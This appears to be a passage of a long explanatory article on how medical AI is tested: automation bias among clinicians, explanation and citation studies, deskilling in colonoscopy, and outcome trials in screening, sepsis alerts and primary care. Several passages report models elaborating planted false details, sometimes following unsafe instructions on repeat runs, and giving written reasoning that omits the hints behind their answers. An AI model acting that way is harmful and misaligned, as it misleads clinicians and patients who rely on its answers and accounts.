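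The Northwell researchers and Epic agree that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it. The researchers concluded this from how widely the results varied, and Epic says it already advises its customers to do so.

### Language models when the conditions change

The same language model can behave differently at a new hospital because it works from different text. One hospital's assistant may search current guidelines, while another's may find a protocol that the hospital withdrew years ago. A 2026 study of radiology questions found that the safety of the models' answers depended more on the evidence supplied with the question than on the size of the model. A hospital may therefore gain more from putting its documents in order than from paying for a larger model. It also can't rely on a test in which someone else chose the documents. Its own test set should include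 out-of-date guidance and notes that contradict each other, since its doctors will meet both.

Errors in the patient's notes cause similar problems. In a 2025 study led by Mahmud Omar, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave six language models short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test that does not exist. The models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models to be careful about doubtful information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. These models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones. However, the false hints that Afolabi and colleagues planted in exam questions misled newer models at least as often.

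Mount Sinai researchers have also tested how models respond to unsafe instructions, and they repeated the runs. Repetition matters because a model may refuse a dangerous instruction once and follow it the next time. If a model follows an unsafe instruction one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. That chance is still about 35% after ten tries and falls to about 4% after 30.

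Averaging over many different questions doesn't solve this. One model might always give dangerous answers to the same tenth of the questions, while another gives a dangerous answer to any question a tenth of the time. Both can get the same score on a single run through a test. Once the hospital had found the questions the first model gets wrong, it could write a specific warning about them. With the second model, a doctor who got a safe answer could get a dangerous one by asking the same question again.

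## Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

If a language model can answer the same question safely once and dangerously the next time, somebody has to notice the dangerous answer, and hospitals usually expect the doctor or nurse who reads it to do so. Blackman and Veerapen's defence of opaque models as one source of advice depends on clinicians catching such errors, and so do laws that require a person to review AI output. Researchers can test whether clinicians catch them by giving them advice that is known to be wrong and counting how many follow it.

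### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

A clinician's average accuracy with AI doesn't show how often she accepts the software's correct answers or how often she rejects its errors, so researchers need to measure each separately. The adoption rate is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the software was right. The resistance rate is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the software was wrong. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and someone who ignores the software scores the reverse.

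If A is the adoption rate and R the resistance rate, the software changes the number of correct answers by roughly

A × (cases only the software got right) − (1 − R) × (cases only the clinician got right).

Suppose only the software is right in 100 cases and only the clinician is right in 30. With an adoption rate of 70% and a resistance rate of 50%, she corrects 70 of her initial answers and changes 15 from right to wrong. Her overall accuracy rises, even though she accepted half of the software's errors that she could have caught.

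Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. It can lead a nurse to act on a false alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. Most experiments test only how people respond to wrong advice, so they can't show how often staff wrongly assume a patient is fine because there was no alert.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists did not first grade the scans alone, so some might have made the same mistakes without the suggestions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

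### Heatmaps on a biased model

Explanations might help clinicians spot bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps.

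One biased model rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as the low bone density common at that age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions.

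| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the prediction rather than the heatmaps. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, though the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

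The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. The heatmaps may have failed because they left doctors too much to work out. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs still has to realise that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. The study was an online survey of fairly young clinicians, who could not examine the patient or order another test, so doctors on a ward might do better.

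### Two melanoma studies

A group at the German Cancer Research Center has tried explanations that need less guesswork. Its software classifies a skin lesion as a melanoma or a harmless mole, names the features behind the diagnosis, such as black dots near the edge, and outlines them on the picture. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians diagnosed lesions first alone, then with the software's diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) left out the unaided round and tracked the clinicians' eye movements.

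| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Accuracy without AI | 66.2% | Not tested |
| Accuracy with the diagnosis alone | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with the explanation too | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| The software's own accuracy in earlier tests | 81% | 86.5% |
| Explanations shown | All, including doubtful ones | Only the one the software rated most likely |

Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The 0.9-point gain with explanations in 2024 could easily be chance. The 2.8-point gain in 2025 probably wasn't, and it amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 pictures. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

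The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for the better result. The software was more accurate and showed less clutter. The doctors also only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 they also had to rate their confidence and trust. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers changed all of these things at once, so nobody knows which change mattered. The two results may not conflict, since both studies found a small gain and the difference in size could be due to chance.

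In both studies, doctors also saw the explanation last, with pictures they had already seen. No group saw the diagnosis twice without the explanation, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the pictures again.

The software had also changed how it reached a diagnosis. In 2024 it used the features, calling a lesion a melanoma if it found at least two suspicious ones. The 2025 version had a separate output for the diagnosis, which the researchers trained partly on pictures without labelled features. The named features therefore explained less about how the network reached its answer, yet the doctors did better. An explanation can help a dermatologist by pointing to a feature worth examining on the skin, even if the network didn't rely on that feature.

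Neither study found that explanations helped doctors catch errors. In the 2024 study, clinicians agreed with the software's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That rise could be due to chance, but their trust in the software clearly increased. In the 2025 study, before dermatologists saw explanations, their eyes paused about 20 times per case when they disagreed with the software and 14 times when they agreed. Doctors may therefore check a wrong diagnosis less closely when they agree with it.

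### What clinicians think and what they do

Clinicians often like explanations that don't change their decisions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging software. They rated only eight of the studies at low risk of bias. Heatmaps tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the software, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that named medical features or showed similar past cases did better in several studies. In one of the studies, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with both the answer and an explanation, so most of the gain came from the answer.

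*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found the same gap between opinion and behaviour in an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors. AI suggestions shifted the doses they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation shifted them no further. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't match how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital will therefore learn little about whether explanations make patients safer by asking staff if they find them helpful.

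Experiments that show clinicians only correct advice can't measure whether they resist wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges this limit. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) instead used a network that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations. In 2021, 94 radiographers and students recorded their own answers, then saw the network's heatmaps and its diagnosis. The feedback made them more accurate except when the network was wrong, and it did not help students on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. The participants trusted the network less by the end.

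It is also unclear who benefits most from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, the gain was largest among clinicians most involved in examining skin lesions, but the 2025 study found no link between benefit and years of experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Susanne Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians gained most. Hospitals can't assume that senior staff will use explanations well or that junior staff need them more.

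### Reasoning from a language model

A language model's written reasons are easier to dispute than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

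| Output | Radiologists' gain over no AI | The model's own accuracy | Share of its wrong diagnoses that radiologists gave too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 points, could be chance | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points, could be chance | 65% for the one listed first | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depends on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. For the list of five diagnoses, the last column counts only the first one.

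In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave the model's wrong answer about as often when it wrote out its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning may have helped in other ways. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with written reasoning and 15 without it, and the radiologists may have accepted a right answer more readily when they could follow the argument.

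Written reasoning still did better than a bare diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. But it did not help significantly when they kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. With 20 cases, one or two can change such results.

The figures for the ranked list are surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. The list may have made a wrong first choice look carefully considered. However, the model made mistakes on different cases in different formats. The radiologists also didn't record their own diagnoses first, and some would have given the same wrong answer without help, so these percentages don't measure how often they resisted the model's errors.

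*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop presenting a model's reasoning to users as an explanation. The text can read like a person weighing evidence and changing their mind, so readers may treat the model as capable of judgement. If they also believe it knows more than they do, they have a reason to defer to it. Lack and colleagues accept that generating the reasoning can improve the answer, and object only to showing it as an account of how the model decided.

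They argue their case without an experiment. The radiologists in Spitzer's study did not follow the model's errors noticeably more often when they saw its reasoning, which is some evidence against the fear. But the objection is consistent with the earlier tests, in which models often did not mention the planted hints behind their answers.

### Citations that support a wrong answer

A citation gives the doctor something outside the model to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from a German group (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer, then kept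 or changed their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were initially wrong and the software was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). When they were initially right and the software was wrong, they resisted its answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%). Both rates depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| | Physician thought at least one source supported the software's answer | Physician thought none did |
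|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a source backed a wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. Cause and effect may run partly the other way, since a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, even though the researchers had told physicians to judge the two separately. Every answer came with citations, so the experiment doesn't show that adding citations reduces resistance from 92% to 35%. Those figures also come from only 48 decisions.

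Physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, the software was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But a source can also support a wrong answer. For example, a guideline might correctly describe the treatment for rosacea when the patient has lupus. A doctor who checks only that the guideline supports the treatment, and not that it fits the patient, will approve the treatment because the mistake is in the diagnosis.

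The software was wrong in 92 of the study's 736 decisions. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of those before they saw its advice, and they kept it in 31. They were initially wrong in the other 44 and corrected none of them after seeing the advice. Physician review therefore stopped about a third of the software's errors.

Physicians also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the software was right. The software alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, a higher share than the physicians who used it. This is a poor reason to remove physicians from clinics, because patients' records, unlike exam questions, often lack some of the facts needed to reach an answer.

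The physicians had to rate every source, which few would do on a busy ward. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. Physicians are probably more careful than people searching the web, but a hospital shouldn't assume its physicians open the links.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians usually need to work out the right answer themselves to reject a wrong one, and they may lose that ability if software does the work every day. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. Four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

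The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 after. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

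It is less certain that the doctors had lost skill. The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, once the examinations with AI were included. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate, even though the software was meant to help find them. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain both low rates.

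Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. She might instead have got used to waiting for the software's box, and so searched less actively on days without it. This would harm patients just as much, but a reminder or regular sessions without AI might fix it, whereas lost skill would require retraining. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software, then testing them all without it on the same recorded examinations.

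### Deciding before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have clinicians make their own decision before they see the software's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think, called cognitive forcing. Their participants were members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but the versions that reduced it most were also the least popular.

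Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in 2022, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, but they found the advice less useful. Recording an answer first therefore seems to make clinicians more likely to reject wrong advice but less likely to accept correct advice. That could be worthwhile if the software is often wrong, but not if it is nearly always right.

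Having clinicians record their own answers first isn't enough by itself. The physicians in the citation study all did so, but still abandoned 15 of their 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the software. The radiographers had also recorded their own answers first.

Kraft and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI help and the addition of explanations affected how well eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or as a check on their finished work. They saw either its answers alone, or its answers with its confidence and the signals that had influenced it. When they used the AI as a check, the version with explanations improved their performance by about 30% over the version without. It also took more time, and most of them preferred to have help from the start. Eight people are too few for a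 firm conclusion, and the researchers scored performance against the same standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI's answers.

### When a second look is worth having

Review is most promising when the clinician has evidence that the software lacks and the authority to act on it. Adam Hart had such evidence when he saw the dialysis catheter. A doctor who has only the same X-ray as the network, and is less confident, has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Even a clinician who catches an error may need a colleague's support, as Hart did.

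Physician review also can't make up for a bad model. In the citation study, only the software was right in 171 decisions and only the physician was right in 48. If the software did so badly at another hospital that those numbers were reversed, physicians with the same adoption and resistance rates would correct about 31 of their own wrong answers and abandon about 60 right ones, so they would do better without the software.

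A hospital could measure these rates among its own staff before relying on them. It could ask clinicians to diagnose old cases with known answers, including some that the software got wrong, before and after seeing the software's output. To estimate a resistance rate of about 65% to within ten percentage points, it would need roughly 90 decisions in which the clinician was right at first and the software was wrong. A good model is rarely wrong, so the hospital would have to select these cases deliberately, and staff who knew this would be more suspicious than usual. Mixing the cases into routine training over several months would give a more realistic result.

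## Do patients do better?

A hospital could know how often its doctors reject the software's bad advice without knowing whether the software makes patients healthier. A more accurate diagnosis may lead to the same treatment as a less accurate one, or come too late to help. Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether their health improves, which takes far longer than testing a model on old scans.

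### From accurate answers to healthier patients

Evidence for a medical AI system can reach any of four steps:

1. The system is accurate on stored cases, such as archived X-rays.
2. It is accurate on live patients, using only the information available at the time.
3. It changes what clinicians do, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner.
4. Patients live longer, recover faster or have fewer complications.

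An accurate AI doesn't necessarily improve doctors' decisions. In a randomised trial published in 2024, some doctors worked through written cases with GPT-4 and others without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while doctors who could use it scored 76% and the others scored 74%. The doctors with GPT-4 may have ignored its good answers, or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

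Few studies measure whether patients do better. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were randomised trials using real-world data. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* includes 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, only three of which measured any effect on care or patients. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who study AI in healthcare, wrote in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that in many cases nobody knows whether AI is improving care. According to the newsletter Dose of AI (2026), they partly blame funders for preferring to pay for new models rather than slow trials of existing ones.

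The number of patients needed is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in death rates, a simple randomised trial needs about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where p is the average death rate and d is the difference between the groups. In the studies pooled by *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, about 14% of patients died. If an alert reduced that to 12%, p would be 0.13 and d would be 0.02, so the trial would need about 4,500 patients with sepsis in each group. If 4% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, that means following roughly 225,000 stays. A trial that randomises whole wards needs even more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

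### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening programmes see enough people for large trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

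Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 per 1,000 found in the other group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman who has one removed goes through surgery she didn't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive, and the screening missed some of them.

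Over two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had an interval cancer. The difference of 11 could easily be chance, although Lund University, which ran the trial, announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met that limit.

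The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Sensitivity did rise by more than chance would readily explain. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found at screening or in the interval after it:

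- with AI, 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI, 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

But this counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the extra detection a benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed. If the AI mainly found cancers early, the next round of screening should find fewer in the AI group. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

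The evidence on workload is stronger. Radiologists found at least as many cancers with 44% fewer readings, which matters in countries short of radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun using the method. The trial comes close to what Alex John London asks for, because it compared an opaque model with usual care in real patients. It also tested the whole arrangement, including who reads which mammogram, so a clinic that used the same software differently couldn't assume the same result. The trial also doesn't show what AI would add in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

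The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the software has changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer.

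In colonoscopy, too, better detection does not establish that patients end up healthier. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible polyps raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

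### Did sepsis alerts save lives?

The best-known study in favour of machine-learning sepsis alerts examined TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University. About 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it, according to Scientific American. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

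The study did not randomise patients. All of them had an alert, so it compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group without the system. Staff may have responded faster to patients with obvious sepsis, who may also have been easier to treat. This could produce the whole result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of dying, while another 1,000 have vague symptoms and a 25% risk. Staff quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones, and quick confirmation does nothing to reduce the risk. Even so, 15% of the quickly confirmed patients would die, compared with about 21% of the others.

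| | Obvious cases | Vague cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 800 | 400 | 80 + 100 = 180 of 1,200 | 15% |
| Confirmed late or never | 200 | 600 | 20 + 150 = 170 of 800 | 21% |

Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the record shows which patients had vague symptoms. A busy ward could create a similar bias, since its staff would confirm alerts late and also give worse care in other ways. Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health, which developed TREWS.

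*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with Epic's first sepsis model and suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. That may be true, but the studies it compares measured different things in different hospitals. Epic's first model also did better in a randomised trial than its reputation would suggest. In the trial, at the emergency department of MetroHealth in Ohio, half of the patients received standard care. For the other half, the record displayed the model's flag and a pharmacist received an automatic message. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 598 patients with sepsis, the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The typical patient spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital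 with the alert, compared with 22.5 without it.

A model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan seems to have helped patients in Ohio. A flag may not need to be very accurate if it prompts someone to get the antibiotics ready. The Ohio trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the message to the pharmacist. It was also small and run at only one hospital, so it needs repeating.

The largest randomised trial here used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes an alert that researchers led by Yaseen Arabi introduced on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021. The alert gives a patient one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and goes off at two points. It first ran silently on every ward. Every two months the researchers switched on the display for another five wards, in random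 order, until all 45 had it.

HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. The relative reduction was about 15% after adjustment, which matters because more wards had the alert later in the trial, and the pandemic changed hospital care over the same months. Staff also ordered more lactate tests and more intravenous fluid, and there were more resuscitation calls and more cases of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials for intensive care staff, advises hospitals to weigh the small absolute reduction in deaths against such harms.

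A nurse could calculate the Saudi score in her head, so the trial supports Cynthia Rudin's preference for simple models. But it compared the score with no alert, so it can't show whether a more complex model would have saved more lives.

Two other trials changed what staff did without showing that patients lived longer. A Thai trial randomly assigned groups of emergency patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. The share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

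In the second trial, doctors received feedback from a language model, based on patient records, on whether their sepsis care had met SEP-1, an American quality measure. Clinical Trials Arena reports that care met the measure for 82.9% of patients with the feedback and 70.1% without it. The largest difference was in a large dose of intravenous fluid, which was missing for 3 of 180 patients with feedback and 16 of 121 without. Better paperwork may explain part of that difference. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, though 301 patients are far too few to rule out a benefit. A higher score on such a measure isn't a benefit in itself. For Adam Hart's patient in Nevada, the protocol called for fluid that he feared would harm her.

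### Language models in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model in live care on a larger scale than most hospitals. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. In July 2025 Penda and OpenAI published a comparison of 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

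These are changes in clinicians' decisions, but patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The reviewers also worked from the written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes alone. OpenAI helped run this study of its own model, which is a reason to repeat it independently.

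A second study, published in 2026, looked for harm from the same kind of tool at 16 Kenyan clinics. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation. The most common harmful recommendations suggested unsuitable drugs or left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or in part, 59% of the time, or in about 46 of every 1,000 visits.

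Follow-up found that none of these patients had come to harm as a result. This doesn't show that the advice was safe, because many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. The figures also can't show that the tool did more harm than good. Clinicians working without the tool give harmful treatment too, and the safety study didn't include a group of them for comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that the tool prevented some mistakes and caused others.

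### AMIE's hundred patients

Google's study of AMIE in Boston tested the more modest question of whether patients could safely chat with the system before an appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that the supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The doctors did speak up three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

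AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Its first choice was right for 55. Three doctors established the final diagnosis by reading each patient's record eight weeks later. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it, so they relied largely on the judgement of the patient's own clinician, who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE's answer could have been counted as correct because the clinician had adopted it. AMIE scored somewhat better on those 52 cases than on the 46 confirmed by a test, although the unconfirmed illnesses may have been easier to recognise.

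Specialists also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had the patient's record and could examine the patient. They may also have had AMIE's suggestions, so their opinions may not have been independent of AMIE's.

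The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. It enrolled 100 people while the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. Google also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through, because the replies had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality, but 50 patients per model are too few to confirm that.

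Above all, the study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. The randomised study with Included Health could show this, because Schaekermann and Chen plan to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare AI with standard practice in remote care. That study was still under way in August 2026, with no published results.

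### The Harvard emergency study

In April 2026 researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess published a study in Science that compared OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024 and since replaced, with two experienced doctors on real emergency cases. The model and the doctors read each patient's record as it stood at triage, partway through the assessment and on admission to hospital. The model did better at all three points. Dose of AI describes one patient with a blood clot in the lung who also had lupus, which the model suggested and the treating doctors had missed.

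The researchers ran the model on real patients' records afterwards, so its answers affected nobody's treatment, although Dose of AI describes the test as having "real stakes". The test is very good evidence of accuracy on stored cases. The triage notes also depended on a nurse's decisions about which questions to ask and which answers to write down. The two doctors had the same notes and couldn't see the patient either, so the comparison was fair, but it tested only part of a doctor's job. Sivanathan and colleagues add that the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

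### Should hospitals wait?

Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Atman Labs, argue that none of this evidence can justify letting a language model triage patients on its own. Triage depends on catching the rare patient in serious danger, and the studies tend to exclude such patients before the test begins. AMIE's study did so openly and for good reasons. They also cite a 2026 test of software that provides primary care on its own. Its first-choice diagnosis agreed with a clinician's 96.3% of the time, excluding cases in which the software was not confident enough. In the excluded cases, the agreement rate was 87.0%. Excluding them is reasonable if the software would pass such cases to a doctor in practice, but the 96.3% then applies only to patients the software handles itself.

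Another worry is that patients leave things out. Someone with a bleed in the brain may report a headache without mentioning that it reached its worst within seconds, and a model that doesn't check for this may suggest a migraine. In an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the information in the patient's account to a fifth. The share of cases in which models flagged that there was too little information to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

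People may also have trouble using a good answer. In a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public, three older models, including GPT-4o, identified the right condition in 94.9% of written scenarios on their own. People who discussed the same scenarios with the models identified the right condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without AI.

Better design may fix some of this. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI that interviewed people systematically produced better diagnoses than ordinary chat. But they point out that AI that is accurate on everyday illnesses may still be unsafe in rare emergencies.

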